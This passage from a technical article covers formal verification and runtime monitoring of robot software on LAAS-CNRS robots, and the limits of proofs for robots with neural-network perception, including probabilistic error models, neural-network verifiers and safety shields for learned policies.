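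HIPPO's overhead on Minnie was much smaller. Dal Zilio and colleagues report that HIPPO ran the whole experiment at 10 kHz in one process, with a load about 5 to 10 percent above that of ordinary GenoM components. The two engines cannot be compared directly from these results because the robots, computers and models differ. However, the results show that running a complete functional layer from its model can add little load.

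According to LAAS-CNRS's *Decisional Architectures*, HIPPO has also controlled a drone at 10 kHz from the drone's small onboard computer. *A formal toolchain for offline and run-time verification of robotic systems* (Dal Zilio, Hladik and colleagues, 2022) uses a drone's flight controller as its main example and suggests monitors that prevent collisions or trigger an emergency landing.

Real-time BIP took longer to reach this stage. In 2018, Foughali and colleagues ran two of Mana's four components on the BIP engine while the other two ran as usual. LAAS-CNRS's *Presentation of the BIP Engine experiment* dates the engine's first run with all of Minnie's components to September 2019.

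### When offline proofs carry over

Ingrand argues that properties proved offline also hold on the robot, because the offline model's reachable states include those of the running version. If every run the robot can produce is also a run of the offline model, then any property that holds for all of the model's runs holds for all of the robot's runs.

Whether R ⊆ M is partly a question about the engine. Dal Zilio and colleagues compared HIPPO's executions with the traces of the formal model to check that the engine follows it. The rest depends on the robot:

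- Every external function must finish within the time the model allows. Engineers have to include HIPPO's rounding to whole ticks in this time.
- Every result must be one that the offline model includes.
- The real clients may send only requests that the offline client could send.
- If the offline model assigns tasks to processor cores, the operating system must do so in the same way.

An option in LAAS-CNRS's HIPPO template makes the first condition easier to analyze. It delays each "sync" until the codel's WCET has passed, even if the codel finishes early. The robot's timing then matches an offline model in which every codel takes exactly its WCET. Without the option, such a model would normally leave out runs in which codels finish early. The option slows the robot, and the timings still differ if a codel exceeds its WCET.

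Even if all four conditions hold, some kinds of property do not carry over.

| Property proved offline | Does it hold on the robot if R ⊆ M? |
|---|---|
| No task overruns its period | Yes, because it holds in every modeled run |
| A stop request always leads to a stop within 141 ms | Yes, for the same reason |
| The landing action can succeed | Not necessarily, because the real landing function might always fail |
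| Every skill can be started again from every reachable state | Not necessarily, because the run that restarts it may exist only in the model |

The last two properties hold when certain runs exist in the model, but the robot may not have those runs. This affects many of the default checks in BT2FIACRE and Proskill, which test whether a node or skill can succeed, fail or stop. If a check finds that no run of the model reaches a state, however, no run of the robot reaches it either.

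A proof of deadlock freedom no longer applies if a codel hangs, because that breaks the first condition above. For example, TINA proves that the offline triple-click program has no deadlock. But if c_report_triple_click never returns in the running version, the receiving process waits at "sync" forever. At the next triple click, the counting process waits for the receiver to accept it, and neither can take another step. Leads-to properties fail in the same way.

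Minnie violated its model's timing constraints more often than the GPS violation mentioned earlier suggests. LAAS-CNRS's published extract from the BIP log contains four timing warnings in less than half a second, one each from the obstacle avoidance, lidar, navigation and GPS components, before the experimenters injected any delay. Minnie kept driving, so the violations did no obvious harm.

An engine can at least detect such departures. *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments* (2016) describes ModelPlex, a related approach that combines proofs about a model with run-time checks so that the guarantees apply to the actual execution.

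### Monitoring and enforcement

A monitor observes a run and reports when a property fails. For example, while HIPPO ran Minnie, it reported tasks that overran their periods and components that might have read a port before anything was written to it. These reports did not change what the robot did.

Enforcement changes the run to keep a property true or to limit the damage when it fails. *On the Runtime Enforcement of Timed Properties* describes it as an extension of runtime verification that also deals with deviations from the expected behavior. For example, Dala must not drive while taking a high-resolution picture, so the engine rejects the conflicting request. Proskill uses both enforcement and runtime verification. HIPPO interrupts a drone's action if an invariant fails, but checks the postconditions without enforcing them.

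Prevention works only for events that the engine controls. It can refuse to start a drive, but it cannot make a lidar scan arrive on time. For such properties, engineers combine a monitor with a corrective action. LAAS added a process of this kind to Minnie's model. Without its logging and with simpler names, it looks roughly like this:

```
from start
  on scan_updated;
  scan_updated := false;
  to watching

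from watching
  select
     wait [200, 200];
     to too_late
  [] on scan_updated;
     scan_updated := false;
     to watching
  end

from too_late
  if track.status = running then
    track.stop := true
  end;
  to start
```

The lidar component sets scan_updated to true whenever it publishes a scan. Each new scan restarts the 200 ms wait. If the wait runs out while the robot is following speed commands, the monitor interrupts that activity, whose stop codel sets the speed to zero.

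LAAS-CNRS's *How to run the Fiacre/Hippo experiment with a monitor* applies the same idea to a simulated Robotnik robot. After a scan, the experimenters delay the laser component by 200 ms, which produces the following trace.

| HIPPO's clock | What happens |
|---|---|
| 42,500 ms | A scan arrives and the monitor starts a new wait |
| 42,700 ms | The wait runs out and the monitor orders a stop |
| 42,701 ms | The delayed scan arrives |
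| 42,703 ms | The speed activity has ended, after commanding zero speed |
| 42,707 ms | The obstacle-avoidance task overruns its period |

The robot stopped although the scan was only about a millisecond late. The overrun in the last row was a side effect of the injected delay, because other tasks had to wait for the laser's port.

The monitor in Minnie's BIP model allows 2 seconds between scans. In a LAAS-CNRS test with a 2-second delay, the robot's stop codel started 5 ms after the monitor reacted.

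In the published code, this monitor could not stop the robot if the control task of Minnie's wheel component were stuck, and it would also block new scans. The lidar component publishes each scan through a rendezvous that includes the monitor, and the monitor accepts a scan only within the 2,000 ms. After that, the lidar component cannot publish until the monitor has ordered a stop, and the monitor can do that only when the control task is idle. Engineers therefore have to check a monitor for deadlocks, like any other addition to a BIP model.

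### Errors a monitor cannot see

The only lidar information Minnie's monitor uses is whether the lidar has published a scan. If mud covers the sensor and the component publishes an empty scan every 100 ms, scan_updated keeps becoming true, so the monitor never reacts. It also doesn't react if a codel shifts every obstacle by a meter.

An engineer could add a variable for the number of points in each scan and have the monitor check it too. A codel would have to compute this number, so the monitor would depend on that codel being correct. Some errors would not show up in a check like this. For example, a neural-network detector can overlook a pedestrian and still return a normal-looking result on time.

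### Reacting in time

A monitor that waits for a deadline to pass can react only after the robot has driven without fresh data. At 6 m/s, Minnie covers 1.2 meters in the 200 ms that the HIPPO monitor allows, and 12 meters in the 2,000 ms that the BIP monitor allows.

Using offline model checking, Dal Zilio and colleagues found that Minnie can take up to 141 ms to react to a stop request, and that it travels 85 cm in that time before it starts to brake. The slowest codel takes only 43 ms, so the delay comes from several steps and waits combined.

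How quickly a stop order takes effect also depends on where it enters the software. On Mana, a Stop request to the motion component interrupts GotoPosition, which publishes a zero speed for the wheel component to pass on. Foughali and colleagues proved that this takes at most 560 ms on four cores, during which a robot moving at 2 m/s travels 1.1 meters. Their 72 ms bound, from the earlier model with a core for every task, applies to interrupting the wheel component's activity directly, as LAAS's monitor for Minnie does.

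A stricter time limit makes the monitor react sooner but causes more unnecessary stops. According to Ingrand's 2019 talk, Minnie's lidar produces ten scans per second, normally about one every 100 ms. An extra 100 ms delay brings the gap between scans close to the monitor's limit. LAAS notes that such a delay does not always stop the robot, because processing times vary. Lowering the limit to 120 ms would catch the delay, but ordinary variation might then trigger the monitor too. The monitor's stops are abrupt because the robot skips its usual deceleration.

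LAAS-CNRS calls monitors based on formal models the "ultimate safeguard" for cases that offline methods cannot handle. But HIPPO runs the monitor in the same process as the components it checks, so a codel that crashes the process also stops the monitor. The robot still needs a way to stop that does not depend on this process, such as a motor controller that cuts the speed when commands stop arriving.

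## What can be proved about a robot with learned components

In Ingrand's 2019 talk, the robot Minnie has to patrol a parking lot "without bumping in people". The proofs about Minnie cover reaction times, periods and ports, but not people. Robots usually tell people from parked cars with a neural network trained on labeled images. UPPAAL, BIP and FIACRE/TINA can all include such a network in a model, but they treat its output as unknown.

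### A network as a timed step

GenoM's translation already reduces every codel to a time interval and a list of possible results, and a codel that runs a neural network is no different. Suppose a detector takes up to 80 ms to output either "clear" or "obstacle". In simplified FIACRE, it becomes:

```
from detecting
  wait ]0, 80];
  select
     report := clear
  [] report := obstacle
  end;
  to publishing
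```

In UPPAAL, the same detector is a location with the invariant x ≤ 80 and one outgoing edge for each output. In BIP, it is a location with two outgoing transitions. None of these models contains the image or the network's weights. If a network outputs a number, such as a distance in meters, the engineer first divides the range into a few classes.

The checker explores both outputs every time, so its proofs cover any network that has these outputs and always finishes within 80 ms, including an untrained one. Engineers can retrain the network without repeating the proofs if it still meets these conditions. They can prove that the detector's task keeps its period, that it never deadlocks with the other components, and that the robot reacts correctly to each output.

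Many networks do the same arithmetic for every image, which makes their worst-case execution time (WCET) easier to measure. However, object detectors often finish by merging overlapping detections, which takes longer in a crowded scene.

### A detector that misses a person

The following example is invented. A robot drives at 2 m/s, and its camera takes an image every 100 ms. The detector processes each image within 80 ms. An "obstacle" output immediately triggers a stop request, and the motors receive a speed of zero within 72 ms, the bound proved for Mana. (On a real robot, the engineer would have to prove this bound again with the detector in the model, because the new task could delay others.)

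TINA can prove that an obstacle report always leads to a stop command within 72 ms, but not that the robot never drives at a person. To state the second property, the engineer adds a process that can put a person in the robot's path at any time. TINA then returns a counterexample in which the detector outputs "clear" for every image and the robot never stops.

To exclude this run, the engineer can assume that the detector never misses a person in more than three consecutive images. The model needs a counter for the misses and a variable that records whether a person was in view when the camera took the image:

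```
from detecting
  wait ]0, 80];
  select
     report := obstacle; misses := 0
  [] on (person_in_image and misses < 3);
     report := clear; misses := misses + 1
  [] on (not person_in_image);
     report := clear; misses := 0
  end;
  to publishing
```

False alarms are still possible, but after three misses the detector has to output "obstacle". The slowest reaction is now as follows.

| Time after the person comes into view | What happens |
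|---|---|
| 0 ms | The camera has just taken an image without the person |
| 100, 200 and 300 ms | The camera takes three images in which the detector misses the person |
| 400 ms | The camera takes the image in which the detector will find the person |
| 480 ms | The detector outputs "obstacle" |
| 552 ms | The motors receive a speed of zero |

The robot covers 2 × 0.552 = 1.10 m before it starts to brake. Each further miss would add 100 ms and 20 cm.

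Engineers use similar limits in safety arguments for cars. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a scenario in which a car approaches a stopped car. The moving car's tracking software loses the stopped car after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more misses lead to a crash.

The proof of the 552 ms bound assumes that the detector never misses a person more than three times in a row, which the tools cannot prove. Testing doesn't easily establish this either, because the probability of four misses in a row depends on how misses are correlated as well as on the miss rate. Suppose the detector misses a person in 5 percent of test images. If misses are independent, the probability of missing a person in four given images in a row is 0.05⁴, or 0.000625 percent, which is one encounter in 160,000. If half of all misses are followed by another miss, the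 probability is 0.625 percent, or one encounter in 160. If misses are fully correlated, so that the detector finds a given person either in every image or in none, it is 5 percent, or one encounter in 20.

The least plausible assumption is that a detector's misses are independent from one image to the next. A person in dark clothes in front of a dark wall is hard to detect in every image. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) argues that the chance of detection depends mainly on such lasting features of the object and its surroundings, and shows a vehicle that a detector loses for three time steps in a row.

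*ERA* (2026) measures a related effect in a navigating agent that estimates depth from images. When the camera had moved 0.18 to 0.5 m between two views of a target, the errors in the two depth estimates had a correlation of 0.87. Averaging the estimates therefore removed only 3 percent of the error, compared with the 29 percent expected for independent errors. The robot in the example moves 0.2 m between images, which is within this range, although *ERA* measured depth errors rather than missed detections.

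### Computing what the network has to guarantee

The limit of three misses was a guess, but a tool can sometimes compute the assumption that a safety property requires. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) does this for an experimental Boeing system that steers airplanes along taxiways. A network called TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the plane's heading and its distance from the center line, and a conventional controller then steers the plane.

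With perfect estimates, their model checker found no errors. They then let the estimates take any value, whatever the plane's true position, and computed which sequences of estimates keep the plane on the taxiway and within a safe angle. The result is a state machine. For a 99-state model of the controller and plane, it had seven states and took less than a tenth of a second to compute. For a finer model with 92,709 states, it had 301 states and took 82 seconds.

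Păsăreanu and colleagues also derived rules for single images, which show that the network's estimate does not always have to be correct. If the plane is right of the center line and heading further right, three of the nine possible estimates are acceptable, because all three make the controller turn left. Industry partners use these rules to work out requirements for the network. But the researchers consider it infeasible to prove formally that the network and camera satisfy the assumption.

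### Why the checker cannot prove the output right

An engineer can write a contract for the result of a handwritten codel such as compute_speed, then try to prove with another tool that the codel satisfies it. A contract for a pedestrian detector would have to define which combinations of pixel values show a pedestrian. Nobody has such a definition, which is why engineers train the detector on examples.

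Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, express the difficulty in a formula. Saddek Bensalem also led the deadlock analysis of the rover Dala. With slightly changed notation, they define the error of a network N as

G = Σₓ [N(x) ≠ f(x)] · O(x),

where the bracket is 1 if the network's output for the input x is wrong and 0 otherwise. The function f gives the correct output, and O(x) is the probability that x occurs in operation. For a pedestrian detector, engineers know f only for images that people have labeled, and people can disagree about a blurred figure in the distance. They can only estimate O, which changes with the place and the weather.

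A geometric safety property can be stated without defining what a pedestrian is. Täubig, Frese and colleagues (2012), whose work appears in Ingrand's 2018 talk, proved the correctness of collision-avoidance software that stops a vehicle if its laser scanner detects anything inside a computed safety zone. The software received a certificate for use in safety-critical systems. They dealt only with static obstacles, and wrote that detecting and tracking people in a verifiable way "appears to be very challenging". Because the software doesn't distinguish pedestrians from other objects, the vehicle also has to stop for a cardboard box.

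Even with a definition, there would be too many inputs to check one by one. TaxiNet's images have 360 × 200 pixels with three color values each. If each value has 256 levels, there are about 10⁵²⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible images.

Model checkers handle infinitely many clock values by grouping them, which works because clocks advance at the same rate and the model only compares them with constants. A neural network multiplies and adds its inputs through many layers of nonlinear functions, so the images that produce a given output don't form groups that a clock zone or state class can describe. Specialized verifiers can handle this arithmetic, but only within limits on the network's size or on how much of the input may vary.

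Conditions can also change after training. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) found in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* that the network classified the plane's heading correctly in 91.25 percent of TaxiNet's bright images but only 53.87 percent of its dark ones. A guarantee based on the bright images would give little assurance about taxiing at dusk. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) proposes measuring whether the assumptions behind a proof still hold in each new environment.

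LAAS-CNRS lists the verification of learned models for perception and decisions as an open challenge, saying that their sensitivity to small changes in input causes false positives that "prohibit their use in critical systems". This is too strong as a description of current practice, since Păsăreanu and colleagues point out that lane-keeping assistants and adaptive cruise control already use neural networks for perception. False positives are also the less dangerous kind of error for the robot in the example, which stops unnecessarily after a false positive but keeps driving after a miss.

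### Measured error rates in a model of the whole system

When engineers can't prove that a network is right, they can measure how often it is wrong and calculate how its errors affect the robot. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2021) did this for static environments using a confusion matrix, a table of how often a classifier gives each output for each true class. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to TaxiNet with 11,108 images and reported results for the plane's heading.

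| True heading | Images | Estimated left | Estimated straight | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,101 | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 7,035 | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 1,972 | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

Each row replaces the free choice with a probabilistic one. For example, when the plane is heading straight, the model picks "left" with a probability of 0.304, and a plane on the center line may then turn right unnecessarily. The model handles distance from the center line the same way. The network put the heading in the correct class in 69.99 percent of images and the distance in 62.39 percent.

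The researchers combined these probabilities with models of the controller and the plane. The model checker PRISM then calculated the probability that the plane moves more than 8 m from the center line, or turns more than 35 degrees from it, within a given number of steps. For 30 steps, this took less than a tenth of a second. The size of the network doesn't affect the calculation time, because the model contains only the network's error rates. UPPAAL's statistical checker could use the same numbers as probabilities on edges.

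The calculated probability is only as accurate as the table. The 0 percent in the top row means the network never mistook left for right in 2,101 images, but at 95 percent confidence the true rate could be as high as 0.14 percent. Păsăreanu and colleagues also computed confidence intervals for the final result, but they left out errors that never occurred in the data, and the calculation exceeded their two-hour limit beyond four steps.

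Correlated errors are a more serious problem. The model draws an independent error at every step, as if each image the plane saw were unrelated to the last. Watson and colleagues measured part of the effect by making separate tables for bright and dark images. They calculated the worst-case probability that the plane strays too far from the center line within 40 steps, given at least a 0.9 probability that it starts on the line and heading straight.

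| Lighting | Probability of straying too far |
|---|---|
| Bright for all 40 steps | 0.030 |
| Bright for 20 steps, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark for 20 steps, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark for all 40 steps | 0.551 |
| Drawn at random at every step | 0.307 |

The last row uses a single table for all images. Its value is ten times too high for a bright day and little more than half the correct value for a dark one. Separate tables solve this for lighting, because the engineers knew lighting mattered and could sort their images by it. Within each table, the model still treats errors as independent from step to step, so it would not capture a worn stretch of center line that misleads the network for ten steps in a row.

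*Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared such calculations with results from a driving simulator. A car approached a stationary car at 20 m/s from 50 m away and braked when the YOLO11 detector recognized it. The moving car crashed in 330 of 500 runs, a safety rate of 34 percent.

To predict this figure, they measured how often the detector found the stationary car at each distance, using 181,000 images from separate runs. When they put the measured rates into the model as exact values, the predicted range never contained the true probability of staying safe. They then replaced each rate with an interval that allowed for sampling error and for changes in the rate between nearby distances. The new range contained the true probability however finely they divided the distances, though it was wide when the division was coarse.

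This is good evidence for using intervals, but the test was favorable because the obstacle was the same model of car in every run. The method for sampling error also assumes independent images. The images came from 500 runs of about 360 images each, and neighboring images in a run look almost the same. The intervals may therefore be too narrow for a detector whose errors persist from one image to the next.

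### Learned policies and learned action models

Unlike a detector, which describes the world and leaves decisions to other software, a learned policy makes the decisions itself. For example, a vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements for a robot arm. In a timed model, this policy is a step that can output any possible command. Engineers can still prove that each command arrives on time and that the arm obeys a speed limit enforced by another component. They cannot prove that the arm ever reaches a target such as a cup, because the timed model allows the policy to keep outputting commands that move the arm away from it.

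Research on these policies also uses the word "verifier", but with a different meaning. The survey *No Free Checker* (2026) covers signals that select training data, provide rewards, rank possible actions or evaluate a policy. Some of these verifiers are learned, and their scores are not proofs.

A policy with only a few discrete inputs is much easier to check. Suppose a network chooses a drone's next skill based on four state variables from Ingrand's Proskill example. The battery level has three values, and the other three variables are yes-or-no: whether the drone is in the air, whether its position estimate is valid and whether its motion is free. This gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 combinations. An engineer can run the network once on each and put the 24 outputs into the FIACRE model as a table. If the network always produces the same output for the same input, the table describes it exactly,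 and TINA can check the resulting program like a handwritten one. The engineer has to make a new table whenever the network changes.

A learned action model predicts, for example, how long a drive will take or whether a grasp will succeed, and a planner uses these predictions to choose actions. The model's output can have the form that model checkers need. Suppose a robot has recorded 200 drives between two rooms, which took 20 to 31 seconds. An engineer can represent the drive's duration as the interval [20, 31], and UPPAAL-TIGA can look for a strategy that meets the mission's deadline for every duration in that interval.

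The proof is then exact, but it relies on an estimated interval. If conditions stay the same, the chance that the next drive takes longer than all 200 recorded drives is 1 in 201. For a mission with ten such drives, the chance that at least one exceeds all the recorded times is 10 in 210, or almost 5 percent. If the robot carries a heavier load or the floor is wet, the recorded drives no longer support these estimates.

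## Error bounds, neural-network verifiers and shields for learned components

UPPAAL, BIP and FIACRE/TINA can prove what follows from an assumption about a learned component, but not the assumption itself. For example, they cannot prove that a detector never misses a person in more than three consecutive images. Neural-network verifiers can prove some properties of the network, and shields can limit what the robot does when the network is wrong.

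### Bounding the output of a network

A neural-network verifier takes a trained network, a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs. It tries to prove that the condition holds for every input in the set, or to find an input that violates it. The set is often a test image and all images that differ from it by at most a given amount in each pixel. The condition is then that the network gives them all the same label.

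Many networks consist mainly of ReLU units, which add up weighted inputs and replace a negative sum with zero, so that ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Suppose a network has two inputs, a and b, each between 0 and 1. Its only unit computes z = 2a − b, and its output is y = ReLU(z) − 2a. The network reports an obstacle if y is below 0.5, and an engineer wants to prove that it does so for all such inputs. A verifier can try three calculations, each more precise than the last.

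1. It bounds each part separately. The sum z lies between −1 and 2, so ReLU(z) is at most 2. Since −2a is at most 0, y is at most 2. This bound is too high because ReLU(z) can only be 2 when a is 1, while −2a can only be 0 when a is 0.
2. It replaces the ReLU with a straight line. For z between −1 and 2, ReLU(z) is never above ⅔(z + 1). Substituting this gives y ≤ ⅔ − ⅔a − ⅔b, so y is at most ⅔, which is still above 0.5.
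3. It splits the problem into two cases. If z is negative, y = −2a. Otherwise y = (2a − b) − 2a = −b. Neither can exceed 0, so the property holds.

In a large network, the verifier passes linear bounds through all the layers and splits a unit into two cases only if its weighted input sum could be either positive or negative. Each split can double the number of cases, so these tools also face a form of state explosion.

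The field compares its tools in a yearly competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track, or 94 percent. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. The following table gives its results for six groups of cases.

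| Task of the network | Inputs in each case | Cases | Proved | Disproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advising aircraft how to avoid a collision | Ranges of five flight values | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Steering a taxiing aircraft | Ranges of position, heading and two values that vary the image | 60 | 59 | 1 |
| Classifying photographs, with 138 million parameters | Changes to one pixel, several or all | 18 | 18 | 0 |
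| Detecting objects with a simplified YOLOv2 | Small changes to an image of 52 × 52 pixels | 72 | 66 | 0 |
| Classifying indoor objects | Tiny camera movements | 100 | 93 | 6 |
| Recognizing traffic signs | Changes to all pixels | 45 | 0 | 36 |

The photograph classifier shows that a verifier can handle a large network if the inputs vary little enough. In the indoor benchmark, the camera typically moves only 10 micrometers forward or rotates 0.00025 degrees. A robot that drives at 2 m/s and takes ten images a second moves 20 cm between images, 20,000 times as far as the camera in the benchmark.

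The traffic sign results show that test accuracy is a poor guide to robustness. The most accurate of the three networks recognized 96.45 percent of German test signs. Yet no verifier proved any of the 45 cases across the three networks, and α,β-CROWN found violations in 36 of them.

### Why robustness is not correct perception

A robustness proof shows that small changes to an image do not change a network's output, but it does not show that the output is correct. A detector that outputs "clear" for every image is perfectly robust. Even when the detector labels the test image correctly, the proof covers only images almost identical to it, which will not include those of the next pedestrian the robot meets. Such proofs therefore cannot establish the limit of three consecutive misses.

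Training a network to be provably robust also tends to reduce its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe six networks trained this way, each tested on 10,000 images. One was correct on 83.54 percent of small photographs. α,β-CROWN proved that it stayed correct on 66.04 percent of them when each color value could change by up to 2/255 of its range. A network trained for changes of up to 8/255 was correct on only 57.19 percent, and provably correct on 35.49 percent. A detector that was right only 57 percent of the time would be of little use on a robot, even if its robustness were proved.

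The two aircraft benchmarks come closer to what a robot needs, because their inputs describe a physical situation. An engineer can state which advice is wrong when another aircraft is approaching from the left, but not which pixel values show a pedestrian. The taxiing benchmark avoids the need to specify pixel values by adding a second network, which generates a camera image from the aircraft's position and heading. The verifier analyzes both networks as one and bounds the steering command over a range of positions. The proof covers only the images that the second network can generate, so someone has to show that these resemble real camera images.

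Verifiers can also be wrong. The organizers penalized 94 answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from α,β-CROWN, because they were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but the competition does not yet require tools to supply a checkable proof when they report that a property holds. On one benchmark, the tool ACT reported that all 200 properties hold, while the next best tool proved 123. Because that benchmark leaves out most images with known counterexamples, the scoring might not expose a false proof.

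### A network inside a behavior tree

A neural-network verifier checks a network on its own, but on a robot the network's output leads to actions that change its next input. BehaVerify can check this whole loop when the network is a leaf of a behavior tree. Serbinowska and colleagues call such trees neuro-symbolic behavior trees.

BehaVerify translates a behavior tree, its variables and a model of the environment into a program for nuXmv. It computes a whole tick as a single step, whereas a simple translation would make every visit to a node a separate step. A state therefore contains only the variables' values at the start of a tick and any free choices made during it. For a tree of 263 nodes, this reduced the time to check a CTL formula from 53 seconds to 0.11 seconds. The simple translation exceeded the five-minute limit at 519 nodes, while BehaVerify's translation took 2.2 seconds to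 check at 2,055 nodes.

BehaVerify can replace the network with a table, as with the 24 skill choices described earlier. Serbinowska and colleagues tested this on a drone that flies to random goals on a 10 × 10 grid with obstacles in 22 cells. A network with 1,000 hidden units takes the drone's position and goal as input, encoded as four numbers with ten possible values each, and outputs a direction or no movement. BehaVerify runs the network on all 10,000 input combinations and stores the outputs in the model as a table with one row per combination. The proof is therefore exact for this network, and nuXmv does not need to process the network's arithmetic.

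They trained two networks to imitate a conventional route planner and checked two properties of each.

| Accuracy on the training data | The drone never enters an obstacle | The drone always reaches a goal that is not in an obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Proved in 0.87 s | Proved in 9.24 s |
| 99.95% | Proved in 0.95 s | Disproved in 33.15 s |

In the counterexample, the second network's output leaves the drone where it is, no closer to its goal. Because the position and the goal are unchanged, the network receives the same input on every later tick and repeats the same output forever. Even at an error rate of 0.05 percent, a single wrong entry in the table can therefore end the mission. In a test of the network on separate inputs, it would count as one small error among thousands of correct outputs.

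The table limits this method to small inputs. If each of the four numbers had 100 possible values, the table would need 100 million rows, and a table for camera images would be infeasible. BehaVerify can also write the network's layers into the model as formulas, but the published experiments do not use this option. The model also assumes that the drone always moves exactly one cell in the chosen direction and that nothing in the environment changes during a tick. Python code generated by BehaVerify has controlled real quadcopters and underwater vehicles, where wind and currents can make the first assumption false.

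### Restricting a policy with a shield

If a policy is too large to check, an engineer can restrict its choices with a shield, a program that blocks unsafe actions while the robot runs. Some shields give the policy a list of safe actions to choose from, and others replace an unsafe choice after the policy makes it. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner explain in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) that the least restrictive shield blocks an action exactly when allowing it would make safety impossible to guarantee.

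Computing a shield requires looking further ahead than the next collision. Suppose a robot is driving towards a wall at 0, 1 or 2 meters per step. In each step it can keep its speed or change it by 1, and then it moves at the new speed. It crashes if its distance from the wall reaches 0.

- A robot 1 m from the wall at speed 2 has not crashed, but it can only slow down to 1 and will hit the wall in the next step. The algorithm therefore marks this state as unsafe.
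- A robot 3 m from the wall at speed 1 would reach that state by accelerating. The shield forbids this and allows the other two actions.
- A robot 2 m from the wall at speed 2 can still brake to speed 1 and then stop. The state is safe, but braking is the only action the shield allows.

The algorithm repeats this reasoning until it finds no more unsafe states. Position alone is not enough to identify them, since a parked robot is safe 1 m from the wall but a moving one may not be. Cano and colleagues prove that a shield may need to store as many past positions as the order of the derivative it limits, so limiting acceleration can require two.

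This is the same kind of game that UPPAAL-TIGA solves for flexible plans, and UPPAAL-TIGA can compute shields for timed games, but physical motion usually needs richer models. *Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that divides a continuous state space into cells and simulates each action from several points in every cell. The tool allows an action if all the cells reached in these simulations are safe. UPPAAL Stratego then uses reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method, to find a policy that chooses only allowed actions.

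The main example is a bouncing ball that a player must hit often enough to keep it from coming to rest. Coshy divided the ball's speed and height into 1,430,000 cells and computed the shield in 218 seconds. A second program reduced the shield to 2,972 regions, small enough for an embedded computer. Stratego then learned to hit the ball as rarely as possible.

| Policy | Average hits in 120 s | Runs in which the ball came to rest |
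|---|---|---|
| Learned without a shield | About 0 | 10,000 of 10,000 |
| Learned with the shield | 34.6 | 0 of 10,000 |

The first policy was bound to fail because its training rewarded only a low number of hits. The second result is more informative because it shows that the shield provided safety while learning improved efficiency. With the shield, the same training goal produced a policy that kept the ball moving. A player that chose at random among the allowed actions also kept it moving, but with more hits than necessary.

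Coshy's shields are not proven safe, because simulating from a few points in a cell can miss a rare outcome. Brorholt and colleagues therefore tested the shielded policy with UPPAAL's statistical checker. With no failures in 10,000 runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.053 percent at 99 percent confidence.

### When the shield's model is wrong

A shield is only as reliable as its model. In the wall example, the shield lets the robot get within 2 m of the wall at speed 2 because, in the model, braking always works. If the floor is wet and the robot fails to slow down in the next step, no safe action is left and the robot hits the wall.

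Many models include probabilities, such as the chance of slipping, and the shield blocks actions that are too risky. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates this with an agent on a slippery floor next to lava. How far the shield keeps the agent from the lava depends on whether the engineer sets the risk threshold at 1 or 0.1 percent.

Such a threshold gives little protection if the probabilities are poorly estimated. If a robot has driven along a ledge 100 times without slipping, a shield that estimates the risk from the observed slip rate will put it at zero and allow the route under a 1 percent threshold, even though the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the risk is almost 3 percent.

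In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) account for uncertainty in the estimated probabilities by replacing each estimate with a set of values that contains the true probability with high confidence. Their shield allows only policies that are safe for every value in these sets, and they prove that it allows all such policies. As the robot collects more data, the sets shrink and the shield becomes more permissive. In their experiments, an existing method that used single estimates could violate the safety requirement.

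*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates the model and the shield during training. In most of its test environments, this led to about as many safety violations as using a shield built from the true model. This approach deals with inaccurate probabilities, but it doesn't help if the model leaves something out, such as a door that can open into the robot's path. People are particularly hard to model, and LAAS-CNRS lists including them in formal models as an open challenge.

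For robots with learned perception, the most important limitation of a shield is that it needs the current state as input, such as the distance to the wall in the wall example. If a neural network supplies that distance and fails to detect the wall, the shield allows the robot to accelerate. Shields therefore protect against bad decisions by a learned policy, but not against errors in the perception they depend on.

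### Checks outside the learned component

Engineers can reduce this dependence by adding other checks around the component. The simplest is an error bound. Suppose a network estimates the distance to the nearest obstacle, and the robot drives at 2 m/s, takes at most 0.2 s to react and brakes at 2 m/s². It then needs up to 2 × 0.2 + 2²/(2 × 2) = 1.4 m to stop. If the network overestimates distances by at most 0.3 m in tests, the robot has to begin reacting when the estimate falls to 1.7 m. TINA can prove the 0.2 s limit, but the 0.3 m limit is measured and may not hold in fog.

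A second sensor helps if it fails in different situations. Suppose a camera misses 5 percent of people and a laser misses 2 percent. If the misses are independent, only 0.1 percent of people go undetected by both. But if the camera also misses everyone the laser misses, that figure is 2 percent, the same as with the laser alone. Rain might affect both sensors, so engineers have to measure how often they fail together.

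A consistency check compares the component's outputs with each other or with physical limits. A person who walks at 2 m/s moves at most 20 cm between two images taken 100 ms apart. If the detector reports a person 3 m ahead and nobody in the next image, the robot can slow down until it has more information. This check can catch a missed detection only if the detector has already reported the person.

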